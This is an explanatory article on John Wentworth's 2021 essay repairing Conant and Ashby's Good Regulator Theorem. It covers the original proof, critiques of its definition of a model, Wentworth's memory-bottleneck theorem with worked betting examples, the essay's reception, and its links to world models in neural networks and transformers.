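# John Wentworth's "Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem"

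## Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem and what it proves

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, posted the essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* on the forum LessWrong on 9 February 2021. It discusses *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that anything good at controlling a system has to be a model of that system. Wentworth argues that their proof does not show this, at least in the usual sense of "making a model". He then proves a different theorem, which gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model.

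The 1970 result, now called the Good Regulator Theorem, comes from cybernetics, which its founder Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Santa Fe Institute's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* gives the theorem a chapter, introduced by James Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Alfred Harwood says it has been cited more than 1,700 times. He wrote his explanation because he found the 1970 paper very hard to read and the existing guides unsatisfactory.

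### Regulators, outcomes and entropy

A regulator is the part of a situation that chooses an action to influence an outcome. Conant and Ashby's example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances, D, include the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light, and how the hunter is standing. They affect the bird and the gun, whose condition is the system state, S. The events in the hunter's brain are the regulator's events, R. The state and the action together determine the outcome, Z, which is a hit or a miss.

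The theorem needs only three of these letters. S is a random variable, meaning that it takes each of its possible values with some probability. The regulator's behavior is a table of conditional probabilities, P(R|S), which gives the chance of each action in each state. A fixed rule ψ then converts action and state into an outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). If every entry in the table is 0 or 1, R is a deterministic function of S, meaning that each state leads to exactly one action.

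What makes a regulator good? Conant and Ashby begin with the natural answer, that it keeps the outcome inside some set of desirable outcomes. They mention a second, that the outcome's typical deviation on some numerical scale is small. Then they adopt a third, and the proof uses only this one: a regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is,

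H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes 2 bits. The attraction of entropy for Conant and Ashby is that it works even where nobody can measure the outcome and can only classify it, as with the species of fish in a trawl.

### From the abstract to the theorem

Conant and Ashby claim in their abstract that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must, under very broad conditions, be isomorphic with the system it regulates, and so making a model is necessary. An engineer who starts work on regulating airport traffic by modeling the airport therefore need not worry that the effort is wasted. Their more ambitious application is to the brain. If the brain regulates its owner's chances of survival, and does so well, then it must work by forming models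 of its environment, and they offer this as the foundation of a "theoretical neurology". By the last page they treat it as settled that the brain has to model its environment, and say that what remains is to measure how efficiently it does so.

The theorem's meaning therefore depends on the word "model", which Conant and Ashby admit is imprecise. They start from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, move to relief models of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, then to subway maps on which only the connections are right, and find no natural line where models stop. They try the mathematical notion of isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, and find that it has about as many definitions as "model" does. They even concede that one could make nearly any assertion true, including their own title, "simply by adjusting the definitions".

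Conant and Ashby settle on a weak definition of a model. The regulator is a model of the system if some mapping h takes each system state to the regulator's action, R = h(S). They prove that the simplest optimal regulator has such a mapping, so its action is a deterministic function of the system state. The theorem does not establish the isomorphism mentioned in their abstract, because nothing requires h to be one-to-one.

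### The proof

Conant and Ashby hold the probabilities of the states and the rule ψ fixed, and ask which tables P(R|S) give the lowest H(Z). For brevity, they assume that all the optimal tables produce the same distribution over outcomes.

The main step is a lemma: under an optimal regulator, each system state leads to only one outcome. Suppose it were otherwise. In some state s the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome a, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome b. Over all states taken together, one of these outcomes is at least as probable as the other; say it is a, so that p(a) ≥ p(b). Now let the regulator choose r₁ a little more often in state s and r₂ a little less. This moves some probability δ from b to a and leaves every other outcome alone. The slope of the entropy as δ grows is

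dH/dδ = log₂ [(p(b) − δ) / (p(a) + δ)],

which is negative for any positive δ, because the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom. So the entropy falls. (If a and b were equally probable to begin with, the first sliver of probability breaks the tie and the same thing happens.) But the regulator was supposed to have the lowest possible entropy already. The contradiction proves the lemma.

An optimal regulator may still choose randomly between two actions in a given state, provided that both lead to the same outcome. In the last step of the proof, Conant and Ashby remove this randomness, which they call unnecessary complexity, by picking one of the actions and giving it probability 1. After they do this for every state, the table contains only zeros and ones. This means that R is a deterministic function of S, which is all the theorem proves.

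Harwood works through a small case with three states, three actions and three outcomes. Each state has probability 1/3. In the first state, action r₁ leads to outcome z₁ and action r₂ leads to z₃. Take a regulator that gets z₁ in the second and third states but tosses a fair coin between r₁ and r₂ in the first. Outcome z₁ then has probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and z₃ has the remaining 1/6. The entropy is

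(5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

The lemma shows that the regulator can lower the entropy by favoring the outcome that is already more likely. If it always takes r₁ in the first state, the outcome is always z₁ and the entropy is 0. Harwood adds a third regulator that also reaches 0 bits, even though it randomizes between r₂ and r₃ in the second state, where both actions give z₁.

| Regulator | Chance of z₁ | Chance of z₃ | Entropy | "Good" in the 1970 sense? |
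|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between r₁ and r₂ in the first state | 5/6 | 1/6 | about 0.65 bits | No, a lower entropy is possible |
| Always r₁ in the first state | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | Yes |
| Coin toss between r₂ and r₃ in the second state | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | No, the randomness is needless |

The third row shows why Conant and Ashby concede, straight after the proof, that some optimal regulators are not models of what they regulate. They add that "the ones which are not are all unnecessarily complex", but "complex" here refers only to randomness. A deterministic lookup table with a billion entries counts as simple, while a tiny device that makes one harmless random choice does not. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much machinery a regulator needs, or what kind.

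### How little "model" means here

One of Wentworth's two complaints about the theorem is that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system. In the problem worth solving, the regulator must choose its action using some data X about the system, so the thing to optimize is P(R|X). Conant and Ashby instead optimize P(R|S), as though the regulator could observe the system's state S directly, and they don't mention that this is a different problem. The difference affects the result, because if a regulator relies on an unreliable gauge, its action may not be a function of S even when it makes the best possible use of the readings. The gauge can give different readings when the state is the same, and the regulator may then act differently.

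On a more charitable reading, which Wentworth thinks is probably what Conant and Ashby had in mind, the regulator receives data from which it could work out S exactly. The paper gives this reading some support. In its basic set-up, both the system's events and the regulator's are functions of the same disturbances D, so a regulator that receives D has all the information it needs to reconstruct S. The proof works on this reading, but it shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it first reconstructed S and then acted on the result. It does not show whether the regulator actually reconstructs S internally.

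The other complaint is that the definition of "model" is so weak that almost anything qualifies. A regulator that is just a wire, passing its input S through unchanged, counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is, because its output R is a deterministic function of S.

The function h need not preserve any information about the state. Harwood points out that in some set-ups the good regulator takes the same action whatever the state. Suppose a greenhouse does best with its roof vent open in all weathers. A vent nailed open is then an optimal regulator with no needless randomness, so by the 1970 definition it is a model of the weather, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at it. Harwood considers the theorem a neat result about random variables and entropy that, taken alone, has little to do with models.

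*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong essay from August 2022, attributes the problem to the misuse of "isomorphism". The paper defines one function as isomorphic to another if the first can be calculated from the second, which makes a constant function isomorphic to every function. A genuine isomorphism is symmetric, but this relation is not: one can calculate the position of the nailed vent from the weather, but not the weather from the vent. The essay mistakenly says that the relation lacks transitivity, but if one can calculate f from g and g from k, one can calculate f from k. The essay concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial, and rejects as false the conclusion drawn from it, that acting optimally requires a model.

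That verdict seems right, and it refutes the claims about theoretical neurology too. A proof that a well-adapted brain's outputs depend in some fixed way on the state of the world does not show that the brain represents the world. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) raises the same doubt from experimental work, noting that artificial-life research has produced many systems that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

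Many people cited the paper for its title, perhaps partly because few could follow the rest. The mathematical physicist John Baez tried in January 2016, for a post on his blog Azimuth called "The Internal Model Principle". He reported getting stuck because the notation was basic but used in nonstandard ways, and he could not find a clear statement of the hypotheses or the conclusion. He instead stated and proved his own guess at what the theorem was meant to be. Harwood later found that a request for a rigorous proof had gone unanswered on a StackExchange site for five years.

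### Low entropy and good outcomes

A commenter under Wentworth's post thought he had been too lenient in describing the paper's use of entropy in place of expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as a choice and not a fault. The commenter imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds on some days and fails on others, so its outcomes vary. A regulator that does nothing gets streets full of garbage every day. The second has the lower entropy, so it counts as the "good regulator" and as having a "model" of the city. Harwood borrows a similar case, a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty, from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a 44-page primer on the theorem.

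One reply in the thread was that "good" only ever meant good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby explicitly define success as minimal H(Z). This is true, and it makes the mathematics defensible, but the title is still open to criticism because readers will take "good" in its ordinary sense.

Wentworth argued in reply that the theorem places hardly any restriction on which variable's entropy the regulator is to minimize, so one can build a variable whose entropy stands in for utility. If the utility U of an outcome has an upper limit, subtracting a constant makes U negative everywhere without changing which policy is best. Each outcome then gets a string of coin flips with an entropy of exactly −U bits, made up of one fair coin for each whole bit and one biased coin for the fraction. An outcome with U = −2.5 gets two fair coins and a third that lands heads about 11 percent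 of the time, which adds roughly half a bit. Because worse outcomes come with more entropy, a regulator that minimizes the combined entropy of outcome and coin flips is driven toward better ones.

Another commenter checked this and found that it does not quite work. Write Z′ for the new variable, which records both the outcome z and its coin flips. Its entropy has two parts,

H(Z′) = H(Z) + H(Z′|Z),

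and only the second, the average entropy of the coins, tracks utility. The first is the spread of the outcomes themselves, and it gets in the way. Compare a policy that yields U = −1 for certain with one that yields −1 or −0.5 with equal chances. The second is better, with an expected utility of −0.75. Yet its total entropy is 1.75 bits, one of them for the uncertainty about which outcome occurs, against 1 bit for the first. Minimizing entropy would pick the worse policy.

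The commenter's correction is to give each outcome coins with an entropy of −U′(z), where

U′(z) = mU(z) − log p(z) + c

for some positive number m and a constant c. The average of the −log p(z) term is just H(Z), so it cancels the unwanted part, and −H(Z′) comes out as m times the expected utility plus c. Minimizing the one is then the same as maximizing the other. There is a price. The number of coins attached to an outcome now depends on how probable that outcome is, and that probability is the very thing the regulator controls. U′ must also never rise above zero, since no coin has negative entropy, and the −log p(z) term grows without limit as an outcome becomes rare. The commenter was unsure whether the construction is always well defined.

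Entropy can therefore stand in for utility, using a somewhat contrived construction, but this does not fix the 1970 paper. The paper's proof needs ψ to return a single outcome for each pair of state and action, and the coin flips make the outcome random even when both are fixed. The original objector accepted that the construction should work without the paper's assumptions of determinism and full information, but held that the paper should have justified its choice of entropy. Wentworth agreed that the original was "still awful" and that its proof does not work with his construction.

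### The thermostat

Harwood introduces the theorem with a thermostat: S is the fluctuating temperature outside, R is the thermostat's response to it, and Z is the temperature of the room. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that an ordinary thermostat has no outdoor sensor. It measures the room temperature, Z, and switches the heat on or off in response. The correct diagram therefore has no arrow from S to R, but it does have one from Z back to R, which makes a loop. Because the theorem's diagram has no loops, Kennaway concluded that the theorem does not apply to the thermostat or to any other control system that senses the variable it controls, which on his account means every control system.

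Harwood replied that diagrams of this type cannot contain loops by definition, but that one can unroll the loop in time. One row of the diagram then shows the room's temperature at successive moments, and another shows the controller's state at the same moments. Each temperature influences the controller's next setting, which influences the next temperature, so no arrow points backward in time.

Kennaway was not persuaded. He answered that time is continuous outside digital electronics and that a room thermostat has no time step. Even after unrolling, he argued, the controller at each step responds to the previous outcome, not to the disturbance. He also pointed to precision temperature controllers, which do a far more demanding job with a single sensor on the controlled temperature and a standard feedback rule. He saw no sign of a model in their manuals. Another commenter answered that sampling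 often enough loses nothing that matters, and that the theorem concerns optimal controllers, while the standard feedback rule is generally not optimal.

Conant and Ashby anticipated a version of this. They distinguish regulation by error, which responds only after something has gone wrong, from regulation by cause, which responds to the disturbance itself. A cow uses both. If its blood cools, a center in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. If icy air hits its skin, its nervous system responds to the cold air directly, and its temperature rises without falling first. Error control can never bring the entropy of the outcome to zero, because an error has to occur before it can be corrected, and they dismiss it as "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They still maintain that the theorem covers it. In their account, though, the error-controlled regulator receives information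 about the disturbance through S, whereas Kennaway's thermostat receives it from Z.

Harwood's unrolling can close that gap if one treats the latest reading of the room's temperature as the state S for the next step. The theorem then applies to each step separately, and it shows that the best thermostat without needless randomness responds to a given reading in one fixed way. Wentworth commented on his own post that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control. The thermostat is consistent with this, since it responds to its readings in a fixed way but has no model of the weather, the walls or the room.

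## Wentworth's repair: when a regulator must store a model

Wentworth first relaxes the theorem's assumptions about what the regulator knows and aims at, while keeping a notion of "model" close to Conant and Ashby's. He then splits the regulator into a part that stores information and a part that acts on it, and proves what the stored information has to be. Readers later named this last result the Gooder Regulator Theorem.

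### Acting as if on a model

The repair starts from the charitable reading of the 1970 paper, in which the regulator receives data X that determine the system state S. X usually contains other information too. Suppose X is a photograph of a dial and S is the dial's reading. Two photographs of the same reading can differ in their lighting, and a regulator could respond to them differently. Conant and Ashby's proof implies that the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action for both. This makes the notion of a model a little less trivial, because the regulator has to ignore everything in X except S.

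Next, Wentworth allows X to leave S uncertain, and he replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the aim. The regulator's policy is a table P[R|X], which gives the chance of each action after each observation. The best expected utility it can reach is

max Σ u(Z) P[Z|R,S] P[R|X] P[S|X] P[X]

= Σ_X P[X] · max Σ u(Z) P[Z|R,S] P[R|X] P[S|X].

The first line sums over X, R, S and Z and takes the maximum over whole policies. The second line moves the maximization inside the sum over X, so that it applies to one observation at a time. This is valid because the total is a weighted sum with one term for each value of X, and each term involves only one row of the policy table. The regulator's choice after one observation therefore doesn't affect the terms for other observations.

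Inside each term, the observation matters only through the posterior, P[S|X]. Two observations with the same posterior therefore have the same best actions. A regulator could break ties between those actions differently for the two observations, but Wentworth counts this as needless complexity, in the spirit of the 1970 paper. So the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the posterior. When X determines S, the posterior gives probability 1 to a single state, so the action is again a function of S.

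Like the 1970 theorem, both results establish only an equivalence. A long table pairing photographs with actions would satisfy them without calculating any posterior.

### The same result for entropy

Wentworth did not know whether the result about posteriors also holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy. The difficulty is that a regulator cannot minimize the entropy of the outcome by considering each observation separately. Suppose there are two equally likely observations, and after either one the regulator can bring about outcome a or outcome b with certainty. If it always picks a after one and b after the other, the outcome has no entropy given either observation, but 1 bit of entropy overall. If it picks a after both, the overall entropy is 0 bits. The best action after one observation therefore depends on what the regulator does after the other.

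Harwood proved the entropy version almost four years later, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). His proof rests on the concavity of entropy: a mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. Suppose that after some observation x the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and otherwise takes r₂. Hold its behavior after every other observation fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took r₁ after x, and B the overall distribution if it always took r₂. The actual distribution is then qA + (1 − q)B, and

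H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

If A and B differ, the left side is strictly larger, so the regulator does better by committing to whichever action gives the lower entropy. If A and B are the same, randomizing makes no difference, and the simplicity requirement rules it out. Either way, the action becomes a deterministic function of X. Because A and B already include the outcomes that follow all the other observations, the argument accounts for the interaction that had made Wentworth unsure.

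Similar reasoning applies to two observations with the same posterior. If the regulator takes different actions after them and this affects the distribution of outcomes, it can lower the entropy by taking one of those actions after both. Otherwise, the difference is unnecessary. Harwood also lets the outcome be random even when the state and the action are fixed, which the 1970 proof did not allow. He does not need Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes.

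### A memory between two observations

To force a model inside the regulator, Wentworth changes the order of events. The regulator receives X, keeps some stored information M, and loses the rest. A second observation, Y, then arrives and settles which game the regulator is playing, meaning how states and actions lead to outcomes. The regulator chooses R from M and Y alone. Wentworth gives four conditions under which M has to be a model:

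1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one part, and the regulator has to hold on to what it needs from X until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
4. The set of games is sufficiently rich: for any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the optimal play differs.

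Intuitively, a regulator that has not yet received the choice of game must keep any information that could matter in any of the possible games. The games depend on S and not directly on X, so X can matter only through the information it carries about S.

As before, one can solve the problem separately for each value of X. The regulator now picks a whole strategy, which is a rule for what to do under each Y, so as to maximize

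Σ P[Y] P[S|X] P[R|X,Y] P[Z|R,S,Y] u(Z),

where the sum runs over Y, R, S and Z. The first factor is plain P[Y], which treats Y as independent of X and S taken together. Y can reveal the game, but it carries no evidence about the state.

The proof would fail without this assumption. Suppose X is the key to a cipher, and Y is an encrypted message that gives the value of S. The key alone carries no information about S, so every key leads to the same posterior, and the theorem would imply that M can be the same for every key. But a regulator that did not store the key could not decode the message.

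For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that only one strategy is optimal for each observation. The proof then has two halves.

If two observations lead to the same posterior, their maximization problems are identical, and because each problem has only one solution, the strategies are identical too. Storing which observation occurred would use memory without improving the result, so a regulator with minimal memory stores the same M for both.

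Two observations with different posteriors must produce different values of M. The fourth condition guarantees a game in which the optimal play differs between the two observations. X can influence the regulator's action only through M, so if M were the same for both, the regulator would use the same strategy for both and play at least one game suboptimally.

M therefore takes the same value for two observations exactly when they lead to the same posterior. Unlike the mapping in the 1970 theorem, this correspondence is one-to-one. A vent nailed open no longer counts as a model of the weather, because a regulator whose best action never changes doesn't need to store anything.

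Wentworth says the conclusion still holds without a unique optimum, because the pressure to save memory would lead the regulator to break ties consistently, but he does not work this case out. This case requires a stricter reading of the fourth condition. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, studies what a summary of an input must retain for the best possible prediction, and shows that ties let a summary merge more inputs. If actions a and b are both optimal after one input and only a is optimal after another, a summary can treat the two inputs as the same, because a is optimal for both. Two posteriors are therefore sure to need different values of M only if they share no optimal action in some game.

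### The Minimal Map Theorem

The result relies on Wentworth's earlier Minimal Map Theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a yes-or-no question q and some data X. The probability P[q|X] keeps all the information in X about q, and one can calculate it from any other summary of X that does the same. Therefore, no such summary can be smaller than P[q|X].

Wentworth uses a story about a dead computer to argue that P[q|X] keeps all the information the data X contains about q. Someone calculates from X that the probability of q is, say, 0.7, and then loses the data. The right probability to assign is still 0.7, so the number alone leaves exactly as much uncertainty about q as the data did. P[q|X] is also minimal, because anyone can calculate it from any other summary f(X) that loses nothing about q. Given such a summary, the rest of X adds nothing about q, so P[q|f(X)] equals P[q|X].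 The same holds for the full distribution P[S|X] when the question is which state the system is in.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a later LessWrong essay, treats the regulator theorems as mere corollaries of this. In what appears to be his reply, Wentworth fully agrees about the original theorem and "at least somewhat" agrees about his own. His theorem still adds a step, because the Minimal Map Theorem starts from a requirement to keep everything X reveals about S, and Wentworth uses games to explain where that requirement could come from.

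The requirement is weaker for a regulator with only one goal. Wentworth argues that predicting outcomes is enough to maximize expected utility, but that only predicting the utility is necessary. He therefore sees no conflict between regulator theorems and model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how good its options are without learning to predict its environment.

### Two bets and three labels

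A small example shows how the number of games determines what the regulator must remember. The state S is 0 or 1, and there are four equally likely observations. In Game 1 the regulator may take a bet that wins 1 unit if S = 1 and loses 1 unit otherwise. In Game 2 it may take a bet that wins 1 unit if S = 1 and loses 3 units otherwise. If p is the probability that S = 1, the average gain is 2p − 1 from the first bet and 4p − 3 from the second, so the first is worth taking when p is above 0.5 and the second when p is above 0.75.

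| Observation | Probability that S = 1 | Average gain from betting in Game 1 | Average gain from betting in Game 2 | Best strategy | Label in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | Decline both | red |
| x₂ | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | Decline both | red |
| x₃ | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Bet in Game 1 only | amber |
| x₄ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Bet in both | green |

A regulator that only plays Game 1 needs to remember whether to bet, and it bets for half of the observations, so 1 bit is enough. This memory does not distinguish 0.6 from 0.9, so Game 1 alone is not a sufficiently rich set of games. If either game may come up, the regulator needs all three labels, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and an entropy of 1.5 bits. This is half a bit less than the 2 bits in X, because the regulator does not store the distinction between x₁ and x₂, which reveals nothing about S.

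The correspondence depends on the regulator being exactly optimal. If the two games are equally common, perfect play earns an average of 0.2 units a round. A regulator that remembers only whether it saw x₄ stores about 0.81 bits and still earns an average of 0.175.

### Where the probabilities are

Wentworth writes that M can encode the posterior in any way but "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". In the example, M matches the three posteriors one-to-one, but the word "amber" doesn't contain the number 0.6. If x₃ had indicated a probability of 0.7, the regulator would have stored the same label and placed the same bets.

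One commenter under the post objected that very different systems can lead to the same optimal M, so one cannot recover the posterior from M alone. The commenter argued that one can recover it from M together with the strategies that the regulator attaches to each value of M. On this view, the regulator as a whole has to model the posterior, but some of that information may be fixed in its design and never pass through M.

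The example supports the complaint about M, but the proposed remedy does not work with only these two games. If a regulator that has stored "amber" bets in Game 1 and declines Game 2, its strategies show only that the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Wentworth's fourth condition requires only that the games distinguish the posteriors that occur, and two thresholds are enough for that here. The commenter's longer argument is about an agent that can play optimally under every possible utility function, and so covers a much larger set of games.

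To recover the exact probabilities, one could offer the regulator a bet at every price. Let game t win 1 − t if S = 1 and lose t otherwise. Its average gain is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t,

so the regulator accepts when t is below p and declines when t is above it. The price at which it switches is the probability itself. Bets at every hundredth would locate p to within 0.01, and only an endless supply of ever finer prices would locate it exactly.

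A single game can also be enough if it offers more actions. Suppose the regulator reports a number and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that number and S. The average penalty is lowest when the regulator reports p. This penalty is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probability. Sevetlidis draws the same contrast for prediction. Inputs with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 can share a representation if only the predicted class counts, but not if the score depends on the probability.

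Even under a scoring rule, M may hold only a label. M could store "amber", with a fixed instruction elsewhere in the regulator to report 0.6 whenever it finds that label. So the commenter is right about where the numbers are, provided the games are fine enough to extract them. It would be more accurate to say that M must *distinguish* exactly the posteriors.

### How much structure the assumptions supply

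Harwood separates behavioral theorems, which concern the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs, from structural theorems, which concern its internal structure. He classes the 1970 theorem, Wentworth's result about posteriors, and his own entropy result as behavioral. They imply nothing about the regulator's internal structure except that it must be able to produce the behavior.

Wentworth's main theorem does describe the regulator's internal structure, and a later comment on LessWrong attributes this to the causal diagram. In the behavioral theorems, the regulator is a single node, so it has no internal structure to describe. Wentworth's final diagram splits the regulator into two nodes, and everything it learns from X must pass from the node that stores information to the node that acts. A reply to the comment suggests a general method, which is to prove a behavioral theorem,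 add an assumption about structure, and derive a structural result from both.

Wentworth's proof fits this recipe closely. Most of it shows that the optimal strategy corresponds one-to-one with the posterior. This is a claim about behavior, so it would hold whatever the regulator's internal structure. The proof uses M only at the end, where it assumes that the strategy depends on X through M and that M contains no unnecessary information.

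Splitting the regulator in two is a mild assumption, because any physical system that receives X, waits, and later acts on it must carry X's influence in its internal state during the wait. We can call that whole state M. The argument that different posteriors require different values of M then applies to every optimal regulator in a sufficiently rich set of games, even one that stores more information than it needs.

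But that argument alone does not distinguish a model from a recording. In the betting example, a regulator could store X in full, then play perfectly by consulting a table with eight entries, one for each pair of observation and game. We could work out the posterior from its memory, but only because we can always do so from the raw data. Only the requirement that M store as little information as possible rules this regulator out, so most of the case for calling M a model depends on that requirement.

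The theorem also restricts only the information kept in M, not the machinery before and after it. A four-entry table could turn the observations into colors, and a six-entry table could turn colors and games into bets, without the regulator calculating any probabilities.

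## How the post was received and how it entered Wentworth's research program

Eight days after Wentworth published his post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized it in the weekly Alignment Newsletter (number 138, February 2021). Shah filed it under mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Wentworth had drawn this connection himself, because he thought an information bottleneck can force a system to use a model in much the same way that it can force one to use an internal optimizer.

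Shah's example was a neural network that classifies images. Training extracts information from a dataset and encodes it in the network's weights. The network later uses the weights, not the dataset, to label new images. Shah concluded that one can think of the weights as a model of the world.

Shah had first posted a draft under the essay, and Wentworth wanted four changes. In the neural network example, S should be whatever one wants to predict. The draft should describe M as holding the information in X that bears on S, which can be much less than the information in S. It should also explain that the second observation determines the game. Finally, Shah had required every aspect of S to be relevant to the task, but the condition is that a difference in S changes the best strategy. For example, a storm that delays a ship by a day on every route affects when the captain arrives, but not which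 route is best.

Some of the confusion came from the 1970 set-up, in which X determines S. Wentworth had dropped that assumption, but Shah, who admitted to skimming the mathematics, missed the change. Wentworth called the revised summary "good enough" and saw no easy way to improve it without making it longer and more technical.

### Hopes for a larger theorem

Abram Demski, another alignment theorist, had wanted to fix the Good Regulator Theorem himself and then combine it with other representation theorems, which show that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if it had probabilities and utilities. He hoped for a single theorem covering an agent's whole ranking of its options, whereas Wentworth's proof uses only the best option. Demski also wanted the theorem to handle logical uncertainty, such as doubt about a mathematical statement the agent has not had time to work out.

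One reply connected the ranking problem to the Blackwell order, a way of comparing sources of information. One source ranks above another if every decision-maker, whatever their goals, can do at least as well with it. David Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when one can produce the lower source by adding noise to the higher one. Take two gauges that each report whether a valve is open, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Flipping a random quarter of the better gauge's readings gives an accuracy of

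0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7,

so nobody has a reason to prefer the worse gauge. Many pairs of sources have no such ranking, because each is better for some decisions. Wentworth's theorem concerns a regulator that cannot take advantage of this, since it must choose what to remember before it knows which decision it faces.

Another commenter conjectured that agents which seek power optimally, while keeping their information costs low, must model the world. Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals. To estimate how much power an action would bring, an agent has to know how well it could then achieve each goal, which resembles preparing for many possible games. Wentworth replied that he would expect exactly this sort of theorem to hold, but that it might be interesting only where the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment. An agent that observes the full state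 has no uncertainty for a posterior to describe, and can look again whenever it needs to.

LessWrong's users judged the post again in the site's review of 2021, in which 238 people voted. The review began with 452 nominations, and the post ranked 106th of the 149 posts in the *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). The post's only reviewer was impressed that mathematics could show something so interesting and important about the world, and wanted someone to turn the post into a paper. The reviewer most valued a conclusion about neural networks from an earlier comment under the post. The reviewer could not assess the mathematics, guessed that it was fairly trivial, and asked for pushback from anyone who thought the praise excessive.

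### Neural networks as regulators

The comment begins from the "lottery ticket" picture of training. A large network contains many smaller ones, a few of which happen to start close to a good solution, and training gives these increasing influence. If the task requires the network to keep early information, and if storage uses scarce resources, the subnetworks that gain influence should contain a component that compresses X and keeps the result until Y arrives. As training continues, this component should come to store exactly the information that has mattered to performance so far.

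The commenter doubted that real training data would fully satisfy Wentworth's fourth condition, because no dataset is likely to make every difference between posteriors matter. The commenter therefore proposed that the more aspects of the world the training tasks make relevant, the more of the world the network will represent. On this view, networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks should build, remember and use internal models of their environments.

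Wentworth called the argument "basically correct". He cautioned that applying the theorem to a particular network requires choosing carefully what counts as the system, the regulator, the two inputs, the stored information and the outcome. The right choice varies with the architecture, though he expected one to exist for most architectures in use.

The choice matters a good deal because Shah's M is the network's weights, which training fixes, while the commenter's M is a working memory that the network fills as it runs. A household robot, for example, might remember the layout of a flat before its owner tells it what to fetch.

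| Part of the theorem | Shah's image classifier | A household robot |
|---|---|---|
| X | The training images and their labels | What the robot sees on a first tour of the flat |
| M | The weights | What the robot remembers of the tour |
| Y | A new image | The owner's request |
| S | The general rule linking images to labels | Where things are in the flat |
| R | The predicted label | The robot's movements |

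The robot fits the theorem well. The classifier fits only if S is a general rule, as in the table. If S were the correct label for the new image, Y would be evidence about S, which contradicts an assumption of the proof. Treating the weights as M is also a problem, because the theorem concerns a procedure that does best on average over all the observations it might have received, here all possible training sets. Ordinary training fits one set of weights to one training set, and a low error on that set does not show that the weights encode a posterior.

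Each of the four conditions can also fail in practice. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and a nearly optimal regulator can ignore distinctions that seldom matter. Many networks receive their whole input at once, so they don't have to carry anything from X to Y. Standard training doesn't directly penalize stored information, and a large network can keep a lot that it doesn't need. On the richness of the games, another commenter warned against cutting M down to fit the observed cases exactly. If the designer has only an approximate idea of which inputs will come, a minimal M overfits, and it would be better to leave some slack for cases that have not yet occurred.

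These objections show that the theorem alone cannot establish that a given network has a world model, though the network may still have one. Finding out requires examining the network itself. One commenter suggested finding whatever part of an agent's internal state persists between two times and treating it as a candidate for M.

### Beliefs inside a transformer

Adam Shai and colleagues made a related search in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict sequences of symbols produced by a simple machine with a few hidden states. An ideal observer who saw only the symbols would maintain a posterior over the hidden states and update it with each new symbol. Because the researchers had built the machine, they could calculate this posterior at every point.

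They then compared it with the network's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. When a machine has three hidden states, each posterior corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for one of their machines these points form a fractal. The researchers found a linear map that recovers this fractal from the residual stream. For another machine, the network's activations distinguished posteriors that gave the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later symbols.

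A comment under this work in May 2024 linked to Wentworth's post. The researchers had found P[S|X], the quantity his theorem identifies, in a network they had not explicitly trained to calculate it. The last result also fits the idea that information is worth keeping if some later task might need it. But the theorem did not predict the finding, because a transformer can look back at the earlier symbols in its input. It doesn't have to compress them into a limited summary, and the experimenters did not penalize it for storing too much. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that networks learn posteriors than that they do so because of Wentworth's conditions.

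### A side project

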